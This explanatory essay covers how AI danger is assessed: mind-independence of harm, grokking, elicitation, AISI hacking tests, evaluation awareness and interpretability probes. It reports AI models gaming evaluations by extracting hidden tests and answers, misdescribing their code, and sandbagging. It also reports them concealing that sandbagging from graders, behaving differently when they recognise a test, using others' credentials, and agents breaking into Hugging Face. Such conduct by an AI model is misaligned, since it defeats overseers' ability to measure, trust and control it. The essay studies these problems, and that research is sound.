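Suppose a terrorist asks how to make a nerve agent and gets the same correct answer from a chemist, a language model and Block's machine. The machine has no intelligence, but the nerve agent would be just as deadly. Searle's man could give the same instructions in Chinese without knowing he was doing so. Both thought experiments assume flawless behaviour, so neither gives any reason to expect a system without a mind to do less damage.

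The claim about harm has its own argument, which doesn't mention minds:

1. A system affects the world only through its outputs.
2. Two systems with the same input-output function and the same access give the same outputs in the same situations, and those outputs reach the same people and machines.
3. So the two systems have the same effects, including the harmful ones.

If the systems are partly random, they have the same effects with the same probabilities.

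"Outputs" must include text, side effects such as heat, and the time a reply takes, because a slow enough system threatens nobody. The argument must also account for what other people can do with each system, since a thief could copy a model's weights onto a disk, but Block's list is too large for any disk. With these additions, the argument is hard to reject.

Block's argument applies to robots as well as chatbots. He says an intelligent being could have eyes that register only patterns of black and white dots, like a newspaper photograph. The number of such patterns is finite, so programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence of them.

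### Whether danger needs a mind

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that asking whether a computer can think is no more interesting than asking whether a submarine can swim. English speakers say that aeroplanes fly but not that submarines swim, and this choice of words has no bearing on how either one moves or on the danger to a ship in the submarine's path. Yet many people still feel that a machine can't be a serious threat unless it understands what it is doing, has experiences or wants something.

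Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Cambridge, largely agrees with Dijkstra in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, but he thinks the everyday meanings of mental words are still worth studying. He calls a mental concept "deep" if it applies only to things that work in a certain way. Nausea is deep because the word refers to particular processes in the body, so a machine is unlikely to have it. He calls a concept "shallow" if it applies to anything with the right pattern of behaviour, more or less regardless of what is inside. Belief and desire are his main candidates. We can say that a colleague who keeps buying lottery tickets wants to win without examining their brain.

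The mental concepts that matter for risk are mostly shallow, meaning that they can apply to a system whether or not it feels anything. An agent that keeps trying new ways around a website's blocks has a worrying tendency even if it never feels frustrated. Any feelings it has would matter a great deal to how people should treat it, but they don't affect whether it gets past the blocks.

"Understanding" has a deep sense and a shallow one. In Searle's deep sense, a system can give flawless answers without understanding. In the shallow sense that teachers use, a pupil who can solve new problems with fractions understands fractions. An AI that lacks understanding in the teacher's sense will fail at harmful tasks that are new to it, which is a good reason to worry less. But this lack is a fact about the AI's input-output function, so people can test for it.

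Philosophers disagree about whether behaving as if it has beliefs and desires is enough for a system to have them. Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for predicting what a system will do by attributing beliefs and desires to it. For example, someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves by assuming that it wants to win and has seen the threat to its queen. Dennett held that such predictions succeed because they pick out a real pattern, and that a system with this pattern has beliefs. Jerry Fodor thought that beliefs were structures in the head that cause behaviour, so a system could be predictable in this way without having any beliefs.

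The chess player loses to the computer on either view, but the disagreement affects how far we can trust predictions about what an AI will do. Shevlin notes that a chess computer's "beliefs" are limited to the game, so they don't help us to predict anything else. If an AI's apparent goal depends on some stable structure inside it, the goal is more likely to persist in a new situation than if it happened to arise from the circumstances of the old one. An AI can cause harm without wanting anything, but knowing what makes it appear to want things would help us to predict that harm.

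The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, argues that the special fear of AI does depend on a confused picture of minds. His argument is roughly this:

1. People who have a special fear of AI imagine "super" versions of human traits, such as intelligence, sentience and intention.
2. These words refer to something coherent only in an entity that has experiences, so that there is "something it is like" to be that entity.
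3. There is nothing it is like to be GPT-3, because text scraped from the internet doesn't give it a world to experience.
4. So the special fears don't refer to anything coherent.

Part of this is a useful warning against extrapolating, as some people do, from a program's ability to look more moves ahead to greater general intelligence. Rao's counterexample is a printed bus timetable, which arguably "thinks" a thousand moves ahead.

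The argument is weak because it assumes that only an entity with experiences can have the relevant traits. An AI's danger depends on its capability, propensity and access, and none of these requires experience. In a discussion of *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism* on LessWrong, a forum where many contributors worry about AI, one reader said that consciousness has very little to do with the fears people usually describe there.

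Rao also accepts that AI has ordinary engineering risks, including killer drones. He counts the power of nuclear weapons to end the world among the ordinary risks of technology, so his distinction between "special" and "ordinary" risks doesn't limit how large the danger can be. He has also said that aligning an AI that did have experiences would be closer to "aligning" with sharks or the virus that causes COVID-19. That virus killed millions of people without having a mind, which counts against the idea that danger requires one. By August 2026, Rao was granting in *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident*, from an AI-assisted section of his newsletter, that a system with mundane parts can be organised in a way that isn't mundane.

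The question of intent came up again after the attack on Hugging Face. In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, denies that the agents had autonomy or intent. She thinks that saying they did helps the company avoid responsibility. She may well be right about that, and it matters when people decide whom to blame, but the agents broke in whether or not they had autonomy or intent.

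### Alike now, different after training

The claim about harm holds only while both systems stay as they are. Developers often train a model further after testing it, and anyone who has the weights can do the same. Two systems that behaved identically before further training can behave differently after it, even if the training is identical.

A network with two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies its input x by u and then by v, so its output is y = u × v × x. In network A, u and v are both 1. In network B, u is 10 and v is 0.1. Both networks return every number unchanged, so they have the same input-output function.

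We now train each of them for one step to output 2 for the input 1. The loss is ½(y − 2)² and the step size η is 0.01. Both outputs start at 1, so the usual training rule adds 0.01 × v to u and 0.01 × u to v.

| Network | Weights before | Output for input 1 before | Weights after | Output for input 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.01 and 1.01 | 1.02 |
| B | 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.001 and 0.2 | 2.00 |

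A single step takes B all the way to the target and A about a fiftieth of the way. Nobody could have predicted this by testing the original networks, because they behaved identically, but anyone who could read the weights could have. Block's machine would differ even more from a language model. Correcting one entry in his list changes one reply, whereas one training step on a model can change its replies to thousands of questions.

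Someone who knew everything about how two models behave today could say that they are equally dangerous now, but not that they would still be equally dangerous after a customer trained both on the same documents.

### A table that passes 3,831 tests

The claim about evidence is wrong because it concerns only the behaviour that someone has seen. Nobody knows everything about how a large model behaves, and the unseen behaviour may be quite different.

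Addition modulo 113 is a good example because it is small enough to check completely. It works like adding hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. On a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, 100 + 50 is 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to check.

Suppose a lookup table contains the right answers for 3,831 of the 12,769 pairs (30%) and wrong answers for the other 8,938. If all the test questions come from those 3,831 pairs, the table will get a perfect score, and so will a system that can add. Since both were certain to get that score, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives no reason to think that the system being tested can add. Testing pairs picked at random from all 12,769 would soon reveal the table's errors, but nobody can pick at random from all the situations in which a language model will be used.

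In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer that behaved much like this table for a long time. They used 30% of the pairs for training and the rest for testing. The network soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the others. Its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". A test that used only the training pairs would have given a perfect score both before and after the jump.

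### How the network adds

To find out what had changed, Nanda and colleagues worked out the finished network's method from its weights. The network adds by rotation rather than by carrying digits as a child does. If 113 points are spaced evenly around a circle, the number 100 is a turn of 100/113 of the circle, and 50 is a turn of 50/113. Together they make one full turn and another 37/113, so they end at the point for 37. Full turns don't change the end point, so the result is the sum modulo 113.

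The network does this with sines and cosines, which give a point's position on the circle. Let w = 2πk/113, where k is a whole number that sets how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around. The network's first matrix converts a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. The middle of the network combines them according to two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

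sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The last stage gives every possible answer c a score that depends on

cos(w(a + b − c))

This equals 1, its highest value, when c is the right answer.

With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. If k is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112, which is 1 short of a full turn. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). With the other four, the same wrong answer gets cosines of −0.99, 0.82, 0.99 and −0.42. If all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

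An elegant account of a network can still be wrong, so the researchers tested this one by deleting parts of the output. Deleting any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse. Deleting everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the parts the explanation leaves out slightly harmed the network's performance. If the network had still relied on a memorised list, which would be spread over all the frequencies, deleting one of the five should have done little harm and deleting everything else should have done much more.

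They then applied the same method to earlier stages of training. An epoch is one pass through the training pairs.

| Epochs | Training pairs | Other pairs | Inside the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Errors fall | Errors stay high | It memorises answers |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Little change | Little change | The rotation method develops |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Still right | Errors suddenly fall | The memorised answers fade away |

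For 8,000 epochs, the network's scores barely changed while its method changed completely. Copies taken at epochs 2,000 and 9,000 would have scored much the same, both on the training pairs and on the others. But after 5,000 more epochs of training, the copy from epoch 9,000 would have been nearly perfect on pairs outside its training data, while the copy from epoch 2,000 would still have been failing on them. This is what happened with networks A and B, though the evidence here is less exact because similar scores don't guarantee identical outputs.

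The jump depends on the training conditions. The researchers used weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero. This setting favours the rotation method, which needs smaller weights than memorising. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never made the jump. With enough training pairs, they learned to handle old and new pairs at about the same time.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a very small network with one task, and that it didn't let them predict when the jump would come. The result seems solid. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) replicated it for 113 numbers and extended the approach to other mathematical operations. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studied simpler two-layer networks, which also learn to place numbers on a circle, and explained how this method reliably develops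 from random starting weights.

### Different methods, same answers

Someone who checked all 12,769 pairs would know that a network could add, but not how. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) calls the rotation method the "clock" and describes networks that use another method, the "pizza". According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), this finding showed that different training settings can produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

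The pizza method also starts by placing the two numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. Suppose the numbers are at 40° and 100°. The midpoint lies in the direction of 70°, and doubling that gives 140°, which is the sum. Unlike the clock method, the pizza method works poorly when the two numbers are almost opposite each other, because the midpoint falls near the centre of the circle and its direction is hard to read. The network then has to rely on its other frequencies.

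Both methods can get every sum right. A full input-output function includes the probability of each answer, so unlike a list of the answers, it might show that one network was less confident about numbers on opposite sides of the circle.

How different the two methods are depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm* reports that some simple networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, which would be 56 for 113, whereas small transformers use far fewer. But it proposes one abstract algorithm that covers the various networks. This is compatible with the finding of Zhong and colleagues, just as two people can both add in columns although one works in decimal and the other in binary.

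The method a network uses doesn't matter to someone who only wants sums. It might matter if an engineer rounded off the weights to save memory, because the pizza network could then start to fail on numbers that are nearly opposite each other. Similarly, the two kinds of thermostat behaved alike until something went wrong with one of them.

A model that refuses every dangerous request in a safety test may have learned to recognise danger, or just the way people usually phrase such requests. The refusals fit both explanations equally well, but only a model that recognises danger would also refuse a dangerous request phrased in a way nobody had thought to test.

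## What behavioural tests show about dangerous capabilities

A genuine success in a test proves that a model has a capability. For example, a model that breaks into a computer can break into computers of that kind. If it fails, it may lack the skill, or it may have had poor tools, a badly worded prompt or too little time. A failure therefore counts against the capability only to the extent that the testers succeeded at elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can.

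The asymmetry is awkward for people who judge a system purely by its behaviour. They have to decide how strongly a failed test suggests that the system lacks a capability, and they can't work that out from the failure alone.

### What it means to have a capability

*What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a definition that explains the asymmetry. Roughly, a model can do something if there is some set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The conditions include the wording of the prompt, the method of picking tokens and any tools in the harness. Testers can therefore show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds. To show that it lacks the capability, they would have to rule out every set of conditions, and they can only try some of them.

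Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who may be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. If he has the skill, he still has it when he is distracted or the light is bad, although he will make mistakes. Similarly, a model can have a capability and still do badly on a test of it. Asking for intermediate steps can raise a model's score without changing its weights, and so did splitting the text into tokens differently on one set of puzzles.

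Successes can mislead too. Kevin might have seen these vases before and memorised the answers, much as the lookup table for addition stores them. Or he might be separating battered vases from well-kept ones, which happens to give the right answer for this collection. He might also be lucky, since even a program that picked every token at random would occasionally answer a hard question correctly.

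That is why the definition includes "tries", which Harding and Sharadin use in a thin sense that doesn't require a mind. An output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording changes. Suppose a user types "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. The answer is right, but the model would presumably have given it for 24 + 34 as well, so it isn't evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin admit that it isn't always clear how much rewording would rule out memorised answers.

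Their demand for reliability is sensible for most purposes but a little strict for dangerous capabilities. They acknowledge that even a single occurrence of some harmful behaviours, such as producing hate speech, may be a concern. An attacker who can try again for a few pounds doesn't need a tool that works every time.

### Taking over a simulated company

The clearest successes so far come from computer hacking. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human professional would need 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

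Three successes in ten attempts show that the model could do this, but not how often it would. Each attempt had a budget of 100 million tokens. Performance was still improving at that limit, so AISI expects better results with a bigger budget.

The network was also easier to attack than many real ones. No staff were defending it, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI had already given it access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has a way in, but that this test can't show for certain whether it could attack well-defended ones. A success proves only that the model can do what it did in the test, so anyone who cites this result as proof of a harder attack is guessing.

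Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other network, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on the technology that controls industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the ordinary office computers that came first, so AISI did not conclude from the failure that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI tested a newer version of the same model. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. The improvement on "The Last Ones" could be luck. If the two versions were equally good and their nine successes fell at random among the twenty attempts, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. The result on "Cooling Tower" is more informative because no model had finished it before. The newer version had different weights,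 so this doesn't prove that the April version could have finished it with better elicitation, but it does show that a failure may be reassuring only for a short time. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI's hacking abilities were doubling every eight months, and revised this in February to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded the faster trend.

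### One model with two scores

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games, gives unusually clear evidence of how much elicitation can change a score. The games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. They don't test dangerous capabilities, but they are useful here because the organisation behind them tested the same model in two harnesses and published both sets of scores together in September 2026.

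ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also carries the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the conversation when it gets long. The table shows the scores for different amounts of reasoning before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
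|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did far better in the better harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort, and the better harness also cost less.

OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The original harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves, leaving the model with only recent moves and a few brief notes. OpenAI has an obvious interest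 in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own runs with Astra also suggest this effect.

ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the Standard harness, because it tests every company's model under the same conditions. Comparing scores across the two harnesses is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many people, including TNW in its own launch coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%.

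But the higher score is the relevant one for judging danger, because a criminal has no reason to use a harness that makes the model lose track of its task. Astra could already do better than 62.7% when that score was published.

### When the model cheats

A high score can also come from cheating, so a test can be hard to interpret even when the model appears to succeed. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person would take. It isn't how long the model can run, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR used over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

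METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In some tasks, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions, and this code revealed the secret tests its work had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one treats such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
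|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. That may be too harsh, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting cheating as success is clearly too generous. The third option is to discard the runs in which the model cheated. This is close to what Harding and Sharadin recommend, since they would discard any output that wasn't an attempt at the task. Here, that removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks and left an interval from 13 hours to nearly six years of full-time work.

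METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It relied instead on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model's skills were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models, and that it wouldn't fully automate AI research. That is a reasonable way to form an opinion, but an independent test should be able to catch a model that has leapt ahead of the trend.

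A model that extracts hidden code from the system testing it has shown some ability to find and exploit weaknesses, and some tendency to do so without permission. Both are relevant to danger, even if the cheating ruins the measurement of programming skill.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. The security company Gray Swan tested how often models exploited flaws in the scoring across 25 scenarios. Rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, UA.News reported in December in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

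### Beginners in a biology laboratory

Some of the most serious worries concern what a person could do with a model's help. Harding and Sharadin treat this as a separate question from what the model can do, and it needs a different kind of test. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. One randomly chosen group could use leading AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

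The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people in either group succeeded for this result to prove that AI doesn't help. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

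Other results suggest a modest benefit. Among people with AI, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

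In the trial, the chatbots of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists in eight weeks, and a benefit much above 2.6-fold on a typical task is unlikely. If AI had raised completion to the planned 40%, about 31 people in the AI group would have finished the core tasks, but only four did. A smaller benefit is still possible, as is a large one for people who know more biology or are better at using AI. Around 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst case or the effect of connecting a model to better tools. On the other hand, the researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a real beginner would have to set up.

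The trial also shows that a model's success on written tests doesn't establish that a beginner can use its answers to produce living cells. These models had outperformed experts on written tests of biology, yet they often gave the beginners wrong DNA sequences, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

In later tests, Anthropic had teams of experts use its Mythos 5.2 model on biological problems. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the results from the company's system card, a document that describes a model's tests and risks. In one exercise, on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they couldn't have done the task in the 16 hours available without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility,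 and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new. The estimates of what participants could have done without AI are opinions, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison between groups with and without it, though they concern a much newer model and more skilled users.

### What a clean record rules out

For some harms, the question is how rare a behaviour is. Suppose a model has the same small probability p of doing something harmful each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

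(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model behaves well in all of 10,000 independent trials, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about 3/10,000, or 0.03%. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 300 failures. Showing with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

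The bound is not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. The same reasoning applies to skills. If a model failed all ten attempts at one of AISI's networks, its success rate could still be as high as 26%. (For such a small number of trials, the shortcut gives 30%, which is a bit too high.)

The rule holds only if the trials are independent. Ten thousand prompts that merely reword a hundred questions may provide little more evidence than a hundred trials, and the bound would then be close to 3%. Real use must also resemble the test. Real users type things that nobody thought to test, and some look for weaknesses. Passing every test in English is also weak evidence of how a system will handle requests in Welsh.

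### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A behavioural test can measure how likely a prompt is to produce a harmful answer, as well as whether it did. If a model refuses two prompts, one might still get a harmful answer once in a thousand tries and the other once in a trillion. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure these probabilities and use them to predict failures that haven't happened yet.

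They can do this because multiplying a model's next-token probabilities along a harmful answer gives the chance that it will produce that exact answer, even if it never does so in the test. A slower method is to put the same prompt to the model many times and count. Jones and colleagues then look at the worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability of harm that only one prompt in n reaches. They found that, for the worst prompts, Q(n) roughly follows the rule

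log(−log Q(n)) = c − k × log n

where c and k are constants. On a graph with log n along the bottom, this is a straight line. They fit the line to the ten worst prompts in a small test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in real use.

In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1% each have at least a 0.01% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst 0.1% have at least a 1% chance. Going from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000 halves −log Q, which means taking the square root of Q. If this trend continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have about a 10% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 100,000 about a 32% chance. A tester who tried each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no harmful answers.

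The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk in 86% of cases. Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous kind, and the method's forecasts of the worst prompt were too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a curve to all the prompts instead of only the worst ones, was too low 72% of the time.

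A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% could mean 0.1% or 10%. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to be the worst in the test. Above all, the method assumes that prompts in real use come from the same source as those in the test, and that attackers don't learn from their failures. It improves on counting zeros by addressing the limited number of trials, but it doesn't correct for differences between the test and real use.

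### When a model recognises a test

Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. The rule of three doesn't account for this, because 10,000 clean trials only put an upper bound on how often the model misbehaves in tests, and it may behave differently in real use.

Apollo Research's *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study with OpenAI, examined how often models mention being tested in the reasoning they write before they answer. In an experimental training run, such mentions rose from 2.0% of samples at an early stage to 20.6% at a late one. The run was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training, so the increase was probably a by-product of the model becoming more capable.

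In the same study, researchers trained models not to take covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules. In OpenAI's o3, covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, while mentions of being tested rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers also altered what o3 wrote about whether it was in a test, and showed that reasoning about being tested makes covert actions less likely. Part of the improvement could therefore come from better recognition of tests. Written mentions appeared in so few samples that the recognition they show probably can't explain most of the improvement, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

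Newer models recognise tests more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes a system card reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research lists its pre-release assessments in *Scheming research*, and reports there that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests at the highest rate Apollo had seen up to May 2026.

Anthropic has looked for the same thing inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of test transcripts, Mythos 5.2's internal activity suggested that it was treating the situation as a test and letting that shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. cheema complains, fairly, that Anthropic says almost nothing about which way those choices went or how much difference they made. Without that information, readers can't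 tell whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

Behavioural tests can make a model look worse than it is in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test measured whether an agent respected a warning it came across while working. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

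This seems to be because many of the models guessed wrongly what the test was for. Another common kind of test hides hostile instructions in a web page or file to see whether the agent ignores them. Models that thought they were in that kind of test respected the warning only 22.8% of the time, compared with 61.3% for those that guessed correctly. To check that the guess was the cause, Hsu and Arnesen told models only that they were being evaluated, which made no significant difference. Telling them the right or the wrong purpose shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. The test only approximately matched real situations, and six models from one company is a small sample, but the experiment shows why knowing that a model recognised a test is not enough to tell which way the result is biased.

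In other cases, recognition does make a model look better. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the pattern is general, a low cheating rate in a recognisable test is weaker evidence than it used to be. In some of the runs where Fable 5.2 cheated, its description of its solution didn't match the code, and peralice at first assumed the automatic grader had made a mistake.

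Testers can make tests more realistic, but newer models may recognise a test that earlier models did not. OpenAI says models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations if a tool's invented replies are inconsistent. According to Infobae, OpenAI also monitors how models behave during training and real use, and gives other AI agents large amounts of computing power to search for failures. Those searches have found models using other people's credentials and fabricating records without telling the user. Finding a failure this way is solid evidence that the problem exists, but finding none is weaker evidence that it doesn't, just as a genuine success in a capability test is stronger evidence than a failure to show the capability.

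### Failing on purpose

Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, is a worse problem for capability tests than evaluation awareness alone, since a model can recognise a test and still do its best. In 2025, Apollo assessed a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found evidence of sandbagging, along with strong evaluation awareness. In its study with OpenAI, Apollo asked o3 to grade a transcript in which o3 itself had sandbagged, and told it that the company would not release the model if anyone found out about the sandbagging. Sometimes o3 graded the transcript honestly only because it had worked out that the grading task was also a test. In rare cases, it believed the developers' claim that nobody could check its reasoning and deliberately marked the transcript as innocent.

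That doesn't mean that most failures are faked. Apollo reported low rates of sandbagging in GPT-5.4, and said in 2025 that models often guessed the purpose of a test wrongly and that it had found no sign of them pursuing long-term goals of their own. But even a moderate suspicion reduces what a failure is worth. In the earlier example of a hacking test, a model with the skill would fail one time in ten and a model without it every time, so a failure lowered the probability of the skill from 50% to about 9%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that a model with the skill would fail on purpose. The probability that it fails becomes

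0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37

and the same result leaves the probability of the skill at about 27%. At a 100% chance of sandbagging, the test would be worthless.

A model can fail a test by hiding a skill, but if it passes without luck or cheating, it has the skill. Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated company network in three out of ten attempts, and this would be equally good proof of the skill if the model had known that the company wasn't real.

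## What examining a model's internals shows

A model that fails a test on purpose still has the skill somewhere in its weights, and its developer has all the weights. The developer can also record every number the model computes while producing an answer, and can run the same prompt again with any of those numbers changed. Neuroscientists cannot do this with a brain. Even so, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the mechanisms behind most of what language models do are unknown.

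Most neurons, the individual numbers in a model's activity, respond to several unrelated subjects. This is probably because a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to a combination of neurons, which researchers call a direction.

Two neurons are enough to show how this can work. Suppose a model places three concepts at equal angles around a circle:

cats = (1, 0), tax = (−0.5, 0.87), rain = (−0.5, −0.87)

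The first neuron goes up for cats and down for both tax and rain, so its value alone is hard to interpret. Instead, we can compare the activity of both neurons with each subject's direction by multiplying matching entries and adding the products. If the activity is (−0.5, 0.87), this gives −0.5 for cats, 1 for tax and −0.5 for rain. Replacing the negative numbers with zero leaves only tax. This method fails if all three subjects come up at once, because their directions add up to (0, 0), which is also what the model would compute for a text about none of them.

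Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its weights and activity. Much of it is a search for directions like these in layers with thousands of neurons, where nobody supplies the labels.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activity. To build one that detects harmful requests, researchers collect examples of harmful and harmless requests, run the model on all of them and record its activity at one layer. They then train the probe to tell the two groups apart:

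P(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

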